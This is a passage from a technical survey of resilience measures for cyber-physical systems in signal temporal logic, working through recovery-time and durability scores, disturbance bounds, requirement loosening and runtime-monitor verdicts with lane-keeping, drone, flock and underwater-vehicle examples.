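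Both numbers are in units of time, whatever φ is about, so one can compare a pair for lane keeping with a pair for a speed limit without rescaling. But neither number depends on how far the car left its lane or exceeded the limit.

### Why time robustness is not enough

Donzé and Maler's time robustness is also measured in units of time, and it appears usable as a recovery time. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) defines it for sampled signals. For a predicate at time t, the right time robustness is the number of steps after t during which the predicate keeps its truth value, positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The left time robustness counts backwards from t. Minimum and maximum then combine the values, as in ordinary robustness. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using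 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the result as the largest shift in time that leaves the verdict unchanged, with the signal's first or last value filling any gap left by the shift.

At t = 2 on the lane trace, the car stays outside for two more samples, so the right time robustness of φ is −2. The recovery time is 3, the smallest shift that brings the car back inside.

The one-step difference makes time robustness ambiguous when a stretch consists of a single sample. At t = 6 the car is inside its lane and about to leave, and at t = 7 it is outside and about to return. Time robustness is 0 at both times. Rodionova and colleagues prove that a formula is true when its time robustness is positive and false when it is negative, but at 0 the formula can be either. Chen and colleagues cite this case as a reason for their own definition, which gives a recovery time of 0 at t = 6 and 1 at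 t = 7.

Applying time robustness to the whole formula R doesn't help either. If the car is outside its lane at t, its score for R can never be positive, however well it recovers. The "until" takes a minimum that includes the last sample outside the lane, and that sample has time robustness 0 because the next one is inside. Left time robustness has the same defect at the first sample inside the lane.

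### Ranking one recovery against another

Quick recovery and long durability can conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller that optimizes both, and gives lane keeping as an example. A car that steers back aggressively returns to its lane sooner but may overshoot and leave again, while a cautious one takes longer to return but then stays in the lane.

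Chen and colleagues therefore rank pairs without deciding which of the two numbers matters more. They compare two pairs in two steps:

1. Replace each number by its sign (+1, 0 or −1) and add the two signs. The pair with the larger sum dominates.
2. If the sums are equal, a pair dominates if it is at least as large in both numbers and larger in one. Otherwise neither dominates.

| Pairs | Sums of signs | Result |
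|---|---|---|
| (1,1) and (−2,3) | 2 and 0 | (1,1) dominates |
| (2,5) and (3,3) | 2 and 2 | neither dominates |
| (5,1) and (3,−1) | 2 and 0 | (5,1) dominates |
| (3,−1) and (−1,5) | 0 and 0 | neither dominates |
| (1,1) and (5,0) | 2 and 1 | (1,1) dominates |

The first row shows why the comparison must take signs into account. Comparing only the numbers would make (1,1) and (−2,3) incomparable, although the first recovery met both bounds and the second came two time units late.

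The last row is harder to defend. Let α = 6. One car returns after one second and stays for exactly the required β. Another returns after five seconds and stays one second longer than β. Both satisfy R, but the order ranks the first car lower, even though it returned four seconds sooner, because it met the persistence bound exactly instead of exceeding it. Exact matches are common with sampled signals and small whole-number bounds. For example, the first return on the lane trace with β = 2 is an exact match, with the pair (3,0).

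A compound formula can receive several pairs. "Or" pools the pairs of its two parts and keeps those that no other pair dominates, so (2,5) and (3,3) both survive. "And" pools them too, but keeps those that dominate no other pair. "Eventually" applies the "or" rule to the pairs from all instants in its interval, "always" applies the "and" rule to them, and "not" reverses both signs in every pair. A pair that is incomparable with all the others is among both the best and the worst. In the pool (−1,2), (1,−2), (2,−1), for example, (−1,2) is incomparable with the other two, so the best pairs are (−1,2) and (2,−1) and the worst are (−1,2) and (1,−2).

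### What mixed signs settle

Chen and colleagues prove that a formula is true if one of its pairs dominates (0,0) and false if (0,0) dominates one of its pairs. A pair that ties with (0,0) doesn't determine whether the formula is true or false. The tied pairs are (0,0) itself and every pair with one positive and one negative number, such as the (3,−1) from the lane trace.

By definition, if the recording is long enough, a single R formula is true exactly when the recovery time is at most α and the durability is at least β. This means that neither number in the pair is negative, so (3,−1) means false and (0,0) means true, even though the two pairs tie.

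This rule does not carry over to compound formulas. The negation of R at t = 2 has the pair (−3,1), which also has mixed signs, but the negation is true. Pairs alone therefore don't always determine whether a formula is true, so an engineer who needs a verdict should also evaluate the formula as an ordinary true-or-false STL formula. The paper's introduction overstates the theorem, describing a formula as true if and only if some pair has two positive numbers. This fails at t = 2 with β = 2, where R is true but its only pair is (3,0).

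### "Always R" forbids new violations

R describes a single recovery, but a long drive may contain many. Chen and colleagues propose G[I] R(α,β)(φ), where I is the time interval. They interpret this formula as requiring every recovery episode in I to satisfy R, and its score as the score of the worst episode.

The definition does not support this reading. "Always" evaluates R at every instant, including those at which φ is true. At those instants R reduces to G[0,β) φ, so if β is at least 2, R is false at the last sample before any new violation. On the lane trace, the car is inside its lane at t = 1 and outside at t = 2, so R is false at t = 1. For α = 6 and β = 2, both of the car's recoveries meet both bounds, and their pairs are (3,0) and (5,2). But G[0,7] R(6,2)(φ) is false, and its score is (6,−1), which comes from t = 1 and t = 6. The car was inside its lane at both instants, so this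 score does not describe a recovery.

The paper's illustration has the same feature. It scores the condition x > 0 with α = 1 and β = 2 over the interval [0,20] and obtains the pairs (−1,2), (1,−1) and (−2,3), from instants 0, 5 and 13. The pair (1,−1) corresponds to a recovery time of 0 and a durability of 1, because the signal was already positive at instant 5 and stopped being so at instant 6.

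With β at least 2, "always R" means that once φ becomes true, it must not fail again during the outer interval. The formula permits only a violation already under way at the start. It therefore rules out the occasional lane departures that Chen and colleagues wanted to allow.

The intended requirement needs a trigger:

G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,2)(φ) )

Now R applies only at the samples outside the lane, t = 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the formula is true. It also covers a violation that is already under way when the recording starts, which a switch-on trigger would miss. Here is how the candidates compare on the lane trace with α = 6:

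| Formula | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,7] R(6,β)(φ) | false | false |
| G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,β)(φ) ) | true | false |
| G[0,7] ( ¬φ → F[0,6] G[0,β) φ ) | true | true |

Only the middle formula separates the two values of β. It rejects β = 3 because the first return lasted two seconds.

The trigger corrects the verdict but not the score. Under the rules for compound formulas, the middle formula with β = 2 gets the pairs (0,0) and (6,−1), which again come from the samples just before a departure, and both tie with (0,0). A list of pairs, one computed at the start of each episode, is more informative. For the lane trace, that list is (3,0) and (5,2).

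### A drone delivery

Chen and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated quadrotor drone that drops packages on two rooftops. The flight lasts 130 seconds, and the load makes the drone spiral as it climbs to the first roof. They set α and β to 4 seconds and applied R to four requirements at time 0. The last two columns of the table follow from the pairs.

| Requirement φ | Pair | Recovery time | Durability |
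|---|---|---|---|
| height at most 120 m throughout | (4, 126) | 0 s | 130 s |
| hover 1 s at the first roof, beginning within 43 s | (0.1, 45.5) | 3.9 s | 49.5 s |
| hover 3 s at the second roof, beginning within 65 s | (−0.2, 65.05) | 4.2 s | 69.05 s |
| at least 1.5 m from the nearest building throughout | (−73.3, 48.7) | 77.3 s | 52.7 s |

R is true for the first two requirements and false for the others.

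In the two delivery rows, "recovery time" means how late the delivery was. The first delivery requirement is false at time 0 because no one-second hover begins within the next 43 seconds. It becomes true 3.9 seconds later, when the 43-second window has moved far enough to include the start of one, so the first such hover begins at 46.9 seconds. By the same reasoning, the hover at the second roof begins at 69.2 seconds.

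The result in the last row depends on where "always" is placed in the formula. Its φ requires the drone to keep its distance for the rest of the flight, so the recovery time of 77.3 seconds runs until the end of the last of several violations. Chen and colleagues also scored "always R" with the plain condition that the drone is at least 1.5 metres away, which gave the pairs (−0.25, 5.8) and (4, −4). The first pair means that the drone at one point took 4.25 seconds to regain its distance, 0.25 seconds too long, and then kept it for 9.8 seconds. On the same flight, the formula in the last row exceeds its recovery bound by more than a minute.

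The pair (4,−4) comes from t = 130, the last instant of the flight, after which there is no recording left to count toward durability. The drone never violated the height limit, so there was no recovery episode, but the limit also scores (4,−4) under "always R". Chen and colleagues describe this score as the worst recovery episode for the height limit.

### A disturbed flock

The other case study simulates a flock of 30 agents for 500 seconds. In three intervals of 50 seconds each, beginning at 100, 250 and 400 seconds, random displacements of up to 20 metres hit 20 of the agents. One requirement is that the flock should never go longer than 60 seconds without being in one piece:

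φ = G[0,500] F[0,60] (the flock is connected)

With α and β set to 30 seconds, the pair at time 0 is (−239.3, 200.7). The requirement became true at 269.3 seconds, 239.3 seconds after the 30-second limit, and then stayed true to the end of the recording. R is therefore false, but Chen and colleagues conclude that their results show the flocking model is resilient to repeated disturbances.

Their conclusion is more reasonable than the pair suggests, because the flock reconnected at 329.3 seconds, not 269.3. At 269.2 seconds φ was still false, so some 60-second window starting then or later contained no connected flock. Every window starting at 269.3 seconds or later contained one. The window from 269.2 to 329.2 seconds must therefore be the last empty one. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the flock reconnected at 329.3 seconds, 29.3 seconds after the second disturbance ended.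 A related requirement limits a cost function that rises when the agents spread out or crowd together. The function returned below its limit 49 seconds after the 280.4-second mark, at 329.4 seconds, which supports this reading.

The 30-second bound was thus close to the flock's actual recovery time, measured from the end of that disturbance. The pair did not show this because φ already contained two temporal operators, and the recovery time of such a formula can differ from the physical recovery time by the length of its windows. Applying R to a state condition without temporal operators, once a trigger occurs, avoids this problem.

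### Recordings that stop too soon

At 269.3 seconds, the flock formula refers to more than the next 500 seconds, but the recording ends at 500 seconds. In such cases, Chen and colleagues repeat the last recorded value for as long as necessary, and warn that this can overestimate recoverability or durability.

In the lane trace, one more second of recording can reverse the verdict. Suppose the recording had stopped at t = 6, when the car was 0.5 metres inside its lane. If we repeat that value up to t = 10, the return at t = 5 appears to last five seconds. For α = 6 and β = 3, the pair at t = 2 becomes (3,2) and R is true. In the full trace, the car leaves its lane at t = 7, so the pair is (3,−1) and R is false. When a recording ends during a hold, we can safely say only that the durability was at least the hold time recorded, and any longer β remains untested.

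### A separate limit on depth

R allows φ to be violated by any amount for up to α. A car that drifts 0.5 metres over the line and one that crosses into oncoming traffic get the same pair if they return to the lane at the same time and stay there equally long. In the drone example, a violation means being closer than 1.5 metres to a building. A drone that hits the wall, bounces off and regains its distance within four seconds scores the same as one that came within 1.4 metres of the wall for just as long.

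Ordinary robustness makes this problem worse because it can increase when the car goes further outside the lane. At t = 2 with α = 6 and β = 2, the robustness of R on the lane trace is 0.1, because the car is only 0.1 metres outside the lane at t = 4. If the car had been 5 metres outside the lane at t = 2, 3 and 4, the robustness would have risen to 0.3, because being further outside satisfies ¬φ by a larger margin.

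Harm that no recovery can undo therefore needs its own requirement, without a grace period. For the lane trace, this could be

G[0,12] d ≥ −1 ∧ G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,2)(φ) )

The first part requires that the car never be more than 1 metre over the line, and the lane trace satisfies it with a margin of 0.5. That margin is best reported separately from the recovery pairs, since a quick recovery cannot make up for a collision. The two thresholds must be far enough apart that crossing the inner one is harmless and leaves time to react.

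Definitions of resilience outside temporal logic often include this second element. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines resilience as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover, and adapt to adverse conditions". R covers recovery, and a hard bound covers part of "withstand". The paper studies systems that detect when risk reaches a set level and then act to reduce it, so recovery can start before any damage occurs.

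### Recovery measured in distance

Some systems recover by moving to a better place. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, carry the recovery formula over to maps, where distances replace times. They use the spatial part of STREL, an extension of STL with operators for routes through a network of locations. The formula "φ₁ reach[a,b] φ₂" means that some route of length between a and b leads to a location where φ₂ holds, and that φ₁ holds at every location before it. Their recovery formula is

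S(d₁,d₂)(φ) = ¬φ reach[0,d₁] ( φ reach[d₂,∞) φ )

It requires a route that reaches a location satisfying φ within distance d₁ and then continues for at least d₂ through locations that all satisfy φ.

Their example is a solar-powered rover that can recharge fully only where it receives at least 1 kilowatt of solar power. It starts at a location without enough sun, with enough charge to travel 9 kilometres. They set d₁ to 9 kilometres and d₂ to 12 kilometres. One route reaches a charging location after 7 kilometres and then continues through charging locations for 17 kilometres. Another reaches a charging location after 8 kilometres and then continues through charging locations for 27 kilometres.

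| Distance to recovery | Distance maintained | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 17 km | (2,5) |
| 8 km | 27 km | (1,15) |

Both routes meet both bounds and neither pair dominates the other, so the score contains both pairs. In the temporal version, a single R formula has only one pair, since a recording has one future, but on a map even the basic formula can have several because routes branch. Routes may not use the same stretch of road twice; otherwise, a rover could accumulate unlimited distance by shuttling between two neighbouring charging locations.

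The problem with "always R" recurs when Zhang and colleagues require S at every location within 5 kilometres of the start. The score of (9,−12) comes from a location where the rover has nothing to recover from, because it can already charge there, but no road leads directly to another charging location.

One suitable route is enough to satisfy S, but the rover may not take it. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work a stricter version that would consider every route onward from the point of recovery. Their map is also static, recording how much sun each location gets but not when, so a route that satisfies S at noon may offer no charging by the time the rover arrives.

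## Disturbances, control and relaxed requirements

The recovery formula R(α,β) describes a signal and need not include what pushed it out of bounds. If a car returns to its lane within α after a light gust and then stays there for β, R is true, but we can't infer from this whether the car would recover from a strong gust. An engineer who wants to know how much a system can withstand also needs a model of how disturbances act on it.

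### The largest tolerated disturbance

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define resilience as the largest disturbance under which a system still satisfies a temporal specification. Their systems move in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k)

Here x is the state, f is a fixed rule and w(k) is the disturbance at step k. Each component of w(k) may take any value between −ε and ε. The resilience of the system for a specification ψ, starting from x, is

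g(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every possible trajectory from x satisfies ψ }

where "sup" is the least upper bound. If even the undisturbed trajectory violates ψ, the resilience is 0.

This number differs from the robustness of a formula. Suppose two cars drive 0.6 metres inside their lane for twelve seconds, and each second a sideways push of up to ε metres may act on them. The first car does not correct its course. The second halves its distance from the 0.6-metre position every second. Without pushes the two signals are identical, and "always φ" has robustness 0.6 for both. But pushes can move the first car by as much as 12ε, so it tolerates only 0.05 metres per second. They never move the second car more than 2ε, so it tolerates 0.30 metres per second. Saoud and colleagues also distinguish robustness, which concerns shifts to a finished trajectory, from real disturbances, which act while the system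 is running and pass through its dynamics.

The definition also applies to recovery. Let the second car start 0.5 metres outside its lane, the lowest point of the lane trace. Its position then follows

d(k+1) = 0.3 + 0.5 d(k) + w(k)

Without pushes, d takes the values −0.5, 0.05, 0.325 and 0.4625, so the car is back after one second. With pushes, the worst case is a push outwards every second. For R(α,3), this gives:

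| deadline α | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest tolerated push | 0.05 m | 0.217 m | 0.264 m | 0.283 m |

A thousand test drives with pushes below 0.05 metres would satisfy R(1,3), but a single push of 0.06 metres could violate it. As the deadline gets longer, the largest tolerated push approaches 0.3 metres but never reaches it. Pushes below 0.3 metres cannot move the car out of its lane again once it is back, so only the deadline limits the size of push the car can tolerate.

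### Which specifications have a computable answer

Saoud and colleagues write specifications in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which counts steps instead of measuring time. For linear systems and sets bounded by linear inequalities, they compute the resilience exactly for two kinds of requirement: being in a set at step N, and staying in a set for N steps. Each requirement must hold for infinitely many disturbance sequences, so they use Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, to replace this condition with a finite number of linear constraints.

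One of their examples has two state components and the rule

x₁(k+1) = 0.1 x₁(k) − x₂(k) + w₁(k)
x₂(k+1) = −0.5 x₁(k) − 0.2 x₂(k) + w₂(k)

After three steps, both components must lie between −3.5 and 2.5. From the starting point (−4, 6), the undisturbed system reaches (−3.184, 0.112), which leaves a margin of 0.316 in the first component. Over three steps, disturbances of size ε can shift that component by at most 2.71ε, so the system tolerates disturbances of size up to 0.316 / 2.71, about 0.1166. The paper gives the same value for the whole square of starting points from −4 to 6 in both components. Checking the four corners is enough to find this value, because the system is linear and the requirement is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable trajectories is also acceptable.

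"And" is easy to handle because a system tolerates the smaller of the disturbances that the two parts tolerate. "Or" is harder because different disturbances can satisfy different parts. In another example from the paper, the next state lands exactly on the shared edge of two adjacent boxes. The slightest disturbance can push it out of either box, so the resilience is 0 for each box alone but 0.5 for "one box or the other". "Eventually" is an "or" over time steps, so Saoud and colleagues give either a lower bound for it or an estimate from randomly sampled disturbances. The recovery formula also falls outside the cases they can solve exactly because it contains "until", although it can be worked out by hand for a system as simple as the car above.

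The sampled estimate is weaker evidence than a bound. For an electric motor that must reach a target range within three steps, the estimated resilience was 0.0485 with 99% confidence. The paper then shows 1,000 random trajectories with disturbances up to that size, and some miss the target. By definition, a single miss means the true resilience is below 0.0485.

For nonlinear systems, the computed resilience depends a good deal on the method. In a cruise-control example, a car must keep its distance and speed within narrow limits and reach a target range after four steps. Bounding the dynamics by linear functions gave a resilience of 0.0042, while a solver that handles the nonlinear formulas directly gave 0.0121, almost three times as much. The larger value corresponds to a variation of only 0.012 metres per second in the speed of the car ahead, far less than in ordinary traffic. The target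 range spans only 30 centimetres in distance and 0.3 metres per second in speed, so the resilience is low partly because the requirement is very strict.

### A controller that aims at recovery

Saoud and colleagues take the controller as given. ResilienC, the controller of Chen and colleagues, instead chooses actions to optimize recovery time and durability, the two numbers in the score of R. It requires a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control inputs, and it plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

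Both objectives depend on when a formula is true or false, so they jump instead of changing smoothly, and methods that follow a slope do not work. Chen and colleagues therefore translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each step, a variable z is 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not. Counters then run backwards from the end of the plan. Applied to part of the lane trace, they give:

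| t | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| steps until φ holds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| steps until φ fails, if φ holds now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| length of the next hold, if φ fails now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first counter grows by one at each step outside the lane and returns to 0 inside it. The second does the reverse. The third copies the length of the next stay inside the lane back to each step of the violation before it. The durability is the sum of the last two rows, so the column for t = 2 contains the recovery time of 3 and the durability of 2 found earlier.

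A solver for such programs can maximize only one objective at a time. ResilienC first maximizes durability with almost no restriction on the recovery time. It then requires recovery at least one step faster than in the previous solution, maximizes durability again, and repeats this until no faster recovery is possible. Finally, it removes every plan whose recovery-durability pair ranks below another's, leaving the best trade-offs.

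In the lane-keeping experiment, a simulated car travels at 10 metres per second and starts outside its lane. The plan covers six seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, with α = 1.8 and β = 2.5 seconds. ResilienC returned three plans:

| Pair | Recovery time | Durability |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 1.5) | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| (0.1, −2.2) | 1.7 s | 0.3 s |
| (0.2, −2.3) | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |

None of the three plans meets both bounds. A plan that did would rank at least as high as they do, so if the list is complete, no steering plan in this model satisfies R. The three tie in the ranking, but for a real car the first is clearly preferable, because it returns to the lane at most 0.4 seconds later than the others and then stays there until the end of the plan.

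The car can follow only one plan, so a selection rule picks one. The car carries out only the first action, and ResilienC computes new plans from the resulting state. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control. Chen and colleagues tried four rules, with these results over the whole drive:

- The fastest recovery gave (0.3, −2.1).
- The longest durability gave (−0.2, 1.5).
- The smallest distance to the ideal pair also gave (−0.2, 1.5).
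- An adaptive rule, which favours whichever objective is currently harder to achieve, gave (0, −1.9).

The adaptive result is the worst of the four in Chen and colleagues' own ranking, although they describe it as a balance between the two objectives. It returned exactly on the deadline and then failed to stay, so its signs add up to −1, compared with 0 for each of the other three.

The first result also casts doubt on the list of plans. The pair (0.3, −2.1) is better in both numbers than the pairs for two of the three plans the optimization initially returned. The drive used the same model and starting state, so a complete list should have contained that pair or a better one. The second experiment, with two delivery robots, has the same problem, because the adaptive rule achieved (2, −1), which no pair on the initial list matches or dominates. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm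 finds every best trade-off but do not explain these differences. The conclusion that no plan could satisfy R is therefore less certain than the proof suggests.

Computing time limits where the method can run. Each lane-keeping decision took 78 milliseconds on average, within the 100-millisecond time step. For the delivery robots, whose requirements combine deadlines with battery levels, a decision took 11.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the controller. They expect the network to be orders of magnitude faster, but the proof about the original algorithm would not cover it.

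### The relation to time-robust control

Rodionova and colleagues' time-robust controller maximizes a single number, the time robustness of φ, and requires it to be positive. Chen and colleagues prove that each of its best plans is also a best plan for ResilienC. They reason that positive time robustness means φ holds from the start, so the recovery time is 0, and that maximizing it makes φ hold for as long as possible.

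This covers only cases that need no recovery. If the car is already outside its lane, the time-robust problem has no solution, but ResilienC can still compare ways of returning to the lane.

The second half of the argument fails for some formulas with "or". Suppose a car may use either of two lanes. Under one plan, it stays in the left lane for five seconds and then leaves the road. Under another, it stays in the left lane for three seconds and then in the right lane for ten. Time robustness takes the larger of the two lanes' values at the start, so it ranks the first plan higher, even though the second keeps the car on the road much longer. The result is therefore safe to use for a single condition, or for several joined by "and", but not for every STL formula.

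### Loosening a requirement and restoring it

Sometimes no available action can meet a requirement. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, let the system replace the requirement with a looser one and tighten it again when conditions improve. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline. It has two requirements:

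- When visibility falls below 20 metres, the vehicle must come within 10 metres of the pipeline in 5 seconds. The system may extend this deadline to 15 seconds.
- The thrust must stay above 100 newtons. The system may lower this threshold to 50.

The numbers in the formulas become parameters, and the designer sets an ideal value and a loosest acceptable value for each. In principle, the system should start loosening a requirement when the surroundings could force a violation whatever the vehicle did. Checking this continuously would take too much computation, so the system waits for designated events, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility. A problem that the designer did not list as an event triggers no adaptation, even if it makes the requirement impossible to meet.

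After such an event, a solver again uses mixed-integer linear programming to choose new parameter values and a sequence of actions together. It minimises the degree of weakening, which Chu and colleagues define as the robustness of the new formula minus that of the old one on the predicted signal. If thrust falls to 80 newtons, the original requirement has robustness −20. Lowering the threshold to 70 raises the robustness to 10, so the degree of weakening is 30. When a thruster works again or the water clears, the solver tightens the requirement as far as the predicted behaviour allows.

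This measure works well for thresholds but poorly for deadlines. At t = 2 on the lane trace, the two-second deadline F[0,2] φ fails with robustness −0.1. Extending the deadline to three seconds raises the robustness to 0.3, a degree of weakening of 0.4. Extending it to either four or seven seconds raises the robustness to 0.5, because the car gets no further inside the lane during the extra three seconds. The degree is therefore 0.6 in both cases, although one deadline is three seconds longer. If the length of the extension matters, the designer has to penalize it separately.

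Chu and colleagues compared their system with TOMASys, an existing framework that responds to each problem with actions fixed at design time. They ran 100 simulated missions with random failures, visibility changes and starting positions.

| | Chu and colleagues | TOMASys |
|---|---|---|
| pipeline inspected, average | 86.10 m | 49.63 m |
| standard deviation | 36.68 m | 23.30 m |

Their vehicle inspected about 74% more pipeline, but its performance varied more from mission to mission. The adaptation added an average of 0.35 seconds to a 0.5-second control cycle, and in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles the solver found no solution.

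The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from loosening requirements. The new system also predicted the effects of different actions and chose among them, while TOMASys dived a preset distance when it lost sight of the pipeline. Chu and colleagues attribute the gain to both differences. Separating their effects would have required testing a third vehicle that planned ahead but kept its requirements fixed.

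### When an assumption about the surroundings fails

Related work uses programs to generate controllers from specifications. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic with true-or-false variables. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees about the system. The generated controller is certain to meet the guarantees only while the assumptions hold, and it may do anything once the surroundings break one.

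In one example, a controller operates a pump in a mine. It must switch the pump on when the water is high and off when there is methane, because running the pump could then cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, deleting the broken assumption makes the specification impossible to satisfy, so one of the two guarantees has to be deleted as well. The generated controller then runs the pump all the time if the methane guarantee is deleted, or never runs it if the water guarantee is deleted.

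Georgescu and colleagues therefore weaken formulas instead of deleting them, by adding conditions or alternatives or by replacing "always" with "always eventually". In another example, a device that grants access to a shared data connection assumes that the connection is never locked. Weakening this to "the connection is always eventually unlocked" lets the device keep all its guarantees, although the new assumption does not limit how long a lock may last.

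Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on five specifications. In each case it found a version that kept all the original guarantees and that they rank above every result of plain deletion. In the mine pump example, no controller can have the pump both on and off when high water and methane occur together. A specification that keeps both guarantees must therefore still assume that under some circumstances the two do not occur together, and this assumption may fail too. The search is also slow, and for the pump it went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications. The researchers recommend preparing for foreseeable failures in advance rather than adapting during operation.

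### What each method needs and promises

| Method | What must be known | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Saoud and colleagues | a model of the system including its controller, and the form of the disturbance | a disturbance size below which the specification always holds, exact only in some linear cases |
| ResilienC | a linear model and the current state | the best trade-offs between recovery time and durability, if the model predicts correctly |
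| Chu and colleagues | a deterministic model, limits on loosening and a list of trigger events | the least loosened requirement that the predicted behaviour meets, if the solver finds one |
| Georgescu and colleagues | a true-or-false specification and the observed violation | a controller that meets its guarantees while the new assumptions hold |

Only the first method considers every disturbance up to a given size. Its result can also cover model errors if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded at each step, because one can treat that deviation as part of the disturbance. ResilienC and the underwater vehicle correct prediction errors by replanning from the measured state, but neither specifies how large those errors may be.

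Combining the approaches would answer the question about the strong gust for a car that ResilienC steers. However, the exact calculations work only for linear systems, and a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step does not respond linearly to the car's position. Neither do most neural-network controllers.

### Who sets the limit

For the underwater vehicle, the solver chooses how far to loosen a requirement, up to a maximum set by the designer. The method does not check whether a 15-second deadline is safe. Chu and colleagues consider their approach unsuitable for safety-critical requirements such as avoiding collisions, since these tend to be hard limits. For the lane trace, a designer might allow a longer deadline for the return but should keep the limit d ≥ −1 fixed.

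Loosening a requirement also changes what a passing verdict means. The lane trace violates a two-second deadline for returning but meets a three-second one. If the deadline were loosened from two seconds to three, a monitor that checks only the current requirement would report no violation for the same drive. The monitor's log should therefore record which version was in force and whether the original requirement held.

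The loosest acceptable value also leaves open how long the system may operate below its ideal. A vehicle whose thrust stays at 60 newtons for the rest of its mission never falls below the permitted minimum of 50. The recovery formula can close this gap:

G ( thrust > 50 ) ∧ G ( thrust ≤ 100 → R(α,β)( thrust > 100 ) )

The first part sets the minimum, and the second sets how long the vehicle may stay below the ideal and how long it must then remain above it. Someone still has to choose the values of 50, α and β using knowledge of the vehicle and its mission.

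Logic may not determine which of two conflicting requirements to give up. Georgescu and colleagues' method for comparing specifications cannot rank the mine pump's two guarantees, because neither is stronger than the other. Someone who knows that methane can explode would keep the pump off, since an explosion is worse than high water. Georgescu and colleagues propose leaving such choices to people with domain knowledge, but warn that an industrial specification may contain too many guarantees for anyone to rank them all reliably. At least the most dangerous conflicts need a decision before deployment, because the pump can follow only one controller.

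## What a finite observation can settle

The "always" in the thrust requirement has no upper time limit, but a monitor observes only a finite part of the mission. That part is enough to settle some verdicts regardless of what happens next, while others can never be settled, however long the monitor runs.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a verdict on a prefix, the part of a trace received so far, by considering every infinite continuation of it:

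- The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula is true on every continuation.
- It is "violated" if the formula is false on every continuation.
- It is "undecided" if the formula is true on some continuations and false on others.

For example, a C++ program may be required not to start a thread until it has finished initializing, which is written as ¬spawn U init. If a thread starts first, the formula is violated. If initialization finishes first, the formula is satisfied, even if the program starts threads afterwards. Until one of these happens, the verdict is undecided. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report success or failure during this period.

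The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one. A monitor that treats each prefix as a complete trace may have to reverse its verdict. On the lane trace, it would evaluate "always eventually φ" as true up to t = 1, false from t = 2 to t = 4, true at t = 5 and 6, false at t = 7 and true again from t = 8.

### How long a bounded formula can stay undecided

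If every temporal operator in a formula has a finite interval, the monitor reaches a verdict by the formula's horizon at the latest, and often sooner. Here are the verdicts on two formulas evaluated at t = 2 on the lane trace, with α = 6 and β = 3, as the samples arrive:

| Latest sample | 2 to 6 | 7 | 8 and 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(6,3)(φ) | undecided | violated | violated | violated |
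| F[0,6] G[0,3) φ | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |

The recovery formula is violated as soon as the car's first return ends, and the stabilization formula is satisfied once the stretch that begins at t = 8 is complete.

For R(α,β) evaluated at t, let r be the recovery time and h the durability. There are three cases:

- If the car is not back by the deadline, the formula is violated at t + α.
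- If it is back in time but leaves too soon, the formula is violated at t + r + h. On the lane trace, this is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.
- If it is back in time and stays long enough, the formula is satisfied at t + r + β − 1.

The wait is longest when the car returns exactly on the deadline. It then lasts α + β − 1 sampling steps, which is eight seconds here. The stabilization formula has the same maximum. In continuous time the maximum is α + β, because there is no last sample before the end of the hold.

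The stabilization formula usually takes longer to fail. The car that repeatedly crosses the lane boundary, with d negative at every even t, violates R(6,3) at t = 4, when its first return ends after one second. The stabilization formula stays undecided until t = 8, when the last permitted start time passes with the car outside the lane.

A verdict may come too late to prevent harm. If the car never came back after t = 2, a monitor of R(6,3) would first report a violation at t = 8. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, therefore search for formulas with a short horizon, which they call the future-reach. In their example, a program learns a requirement from six-second drives, some of which ended in a collision. The shortest formula that separates the collisions from the other drives is F[0,3] brake, which requires the car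 to brake every three seconds whether or not anything is in the way. A longer formula, "if an obstacle is too close, brake within one second", also separates them, and its horizon is one second instead of three. The researchers expect engineers to prefer it for safety-critical monitoring.

A monitor can also report the minimum time until a verdict is possible. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) adds this time to the "undecided" verdict, so nobody needs to query the monitor before then. At t = 2 on the lane trace, the minimum is two seconds for R(6,3), because the car could return at t = 3 and leave again at t = 4. For the stabilization formula it is three seconds, the time needed to complete a hold that begins at t = 3.

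### Formulas that stay undecided for ever

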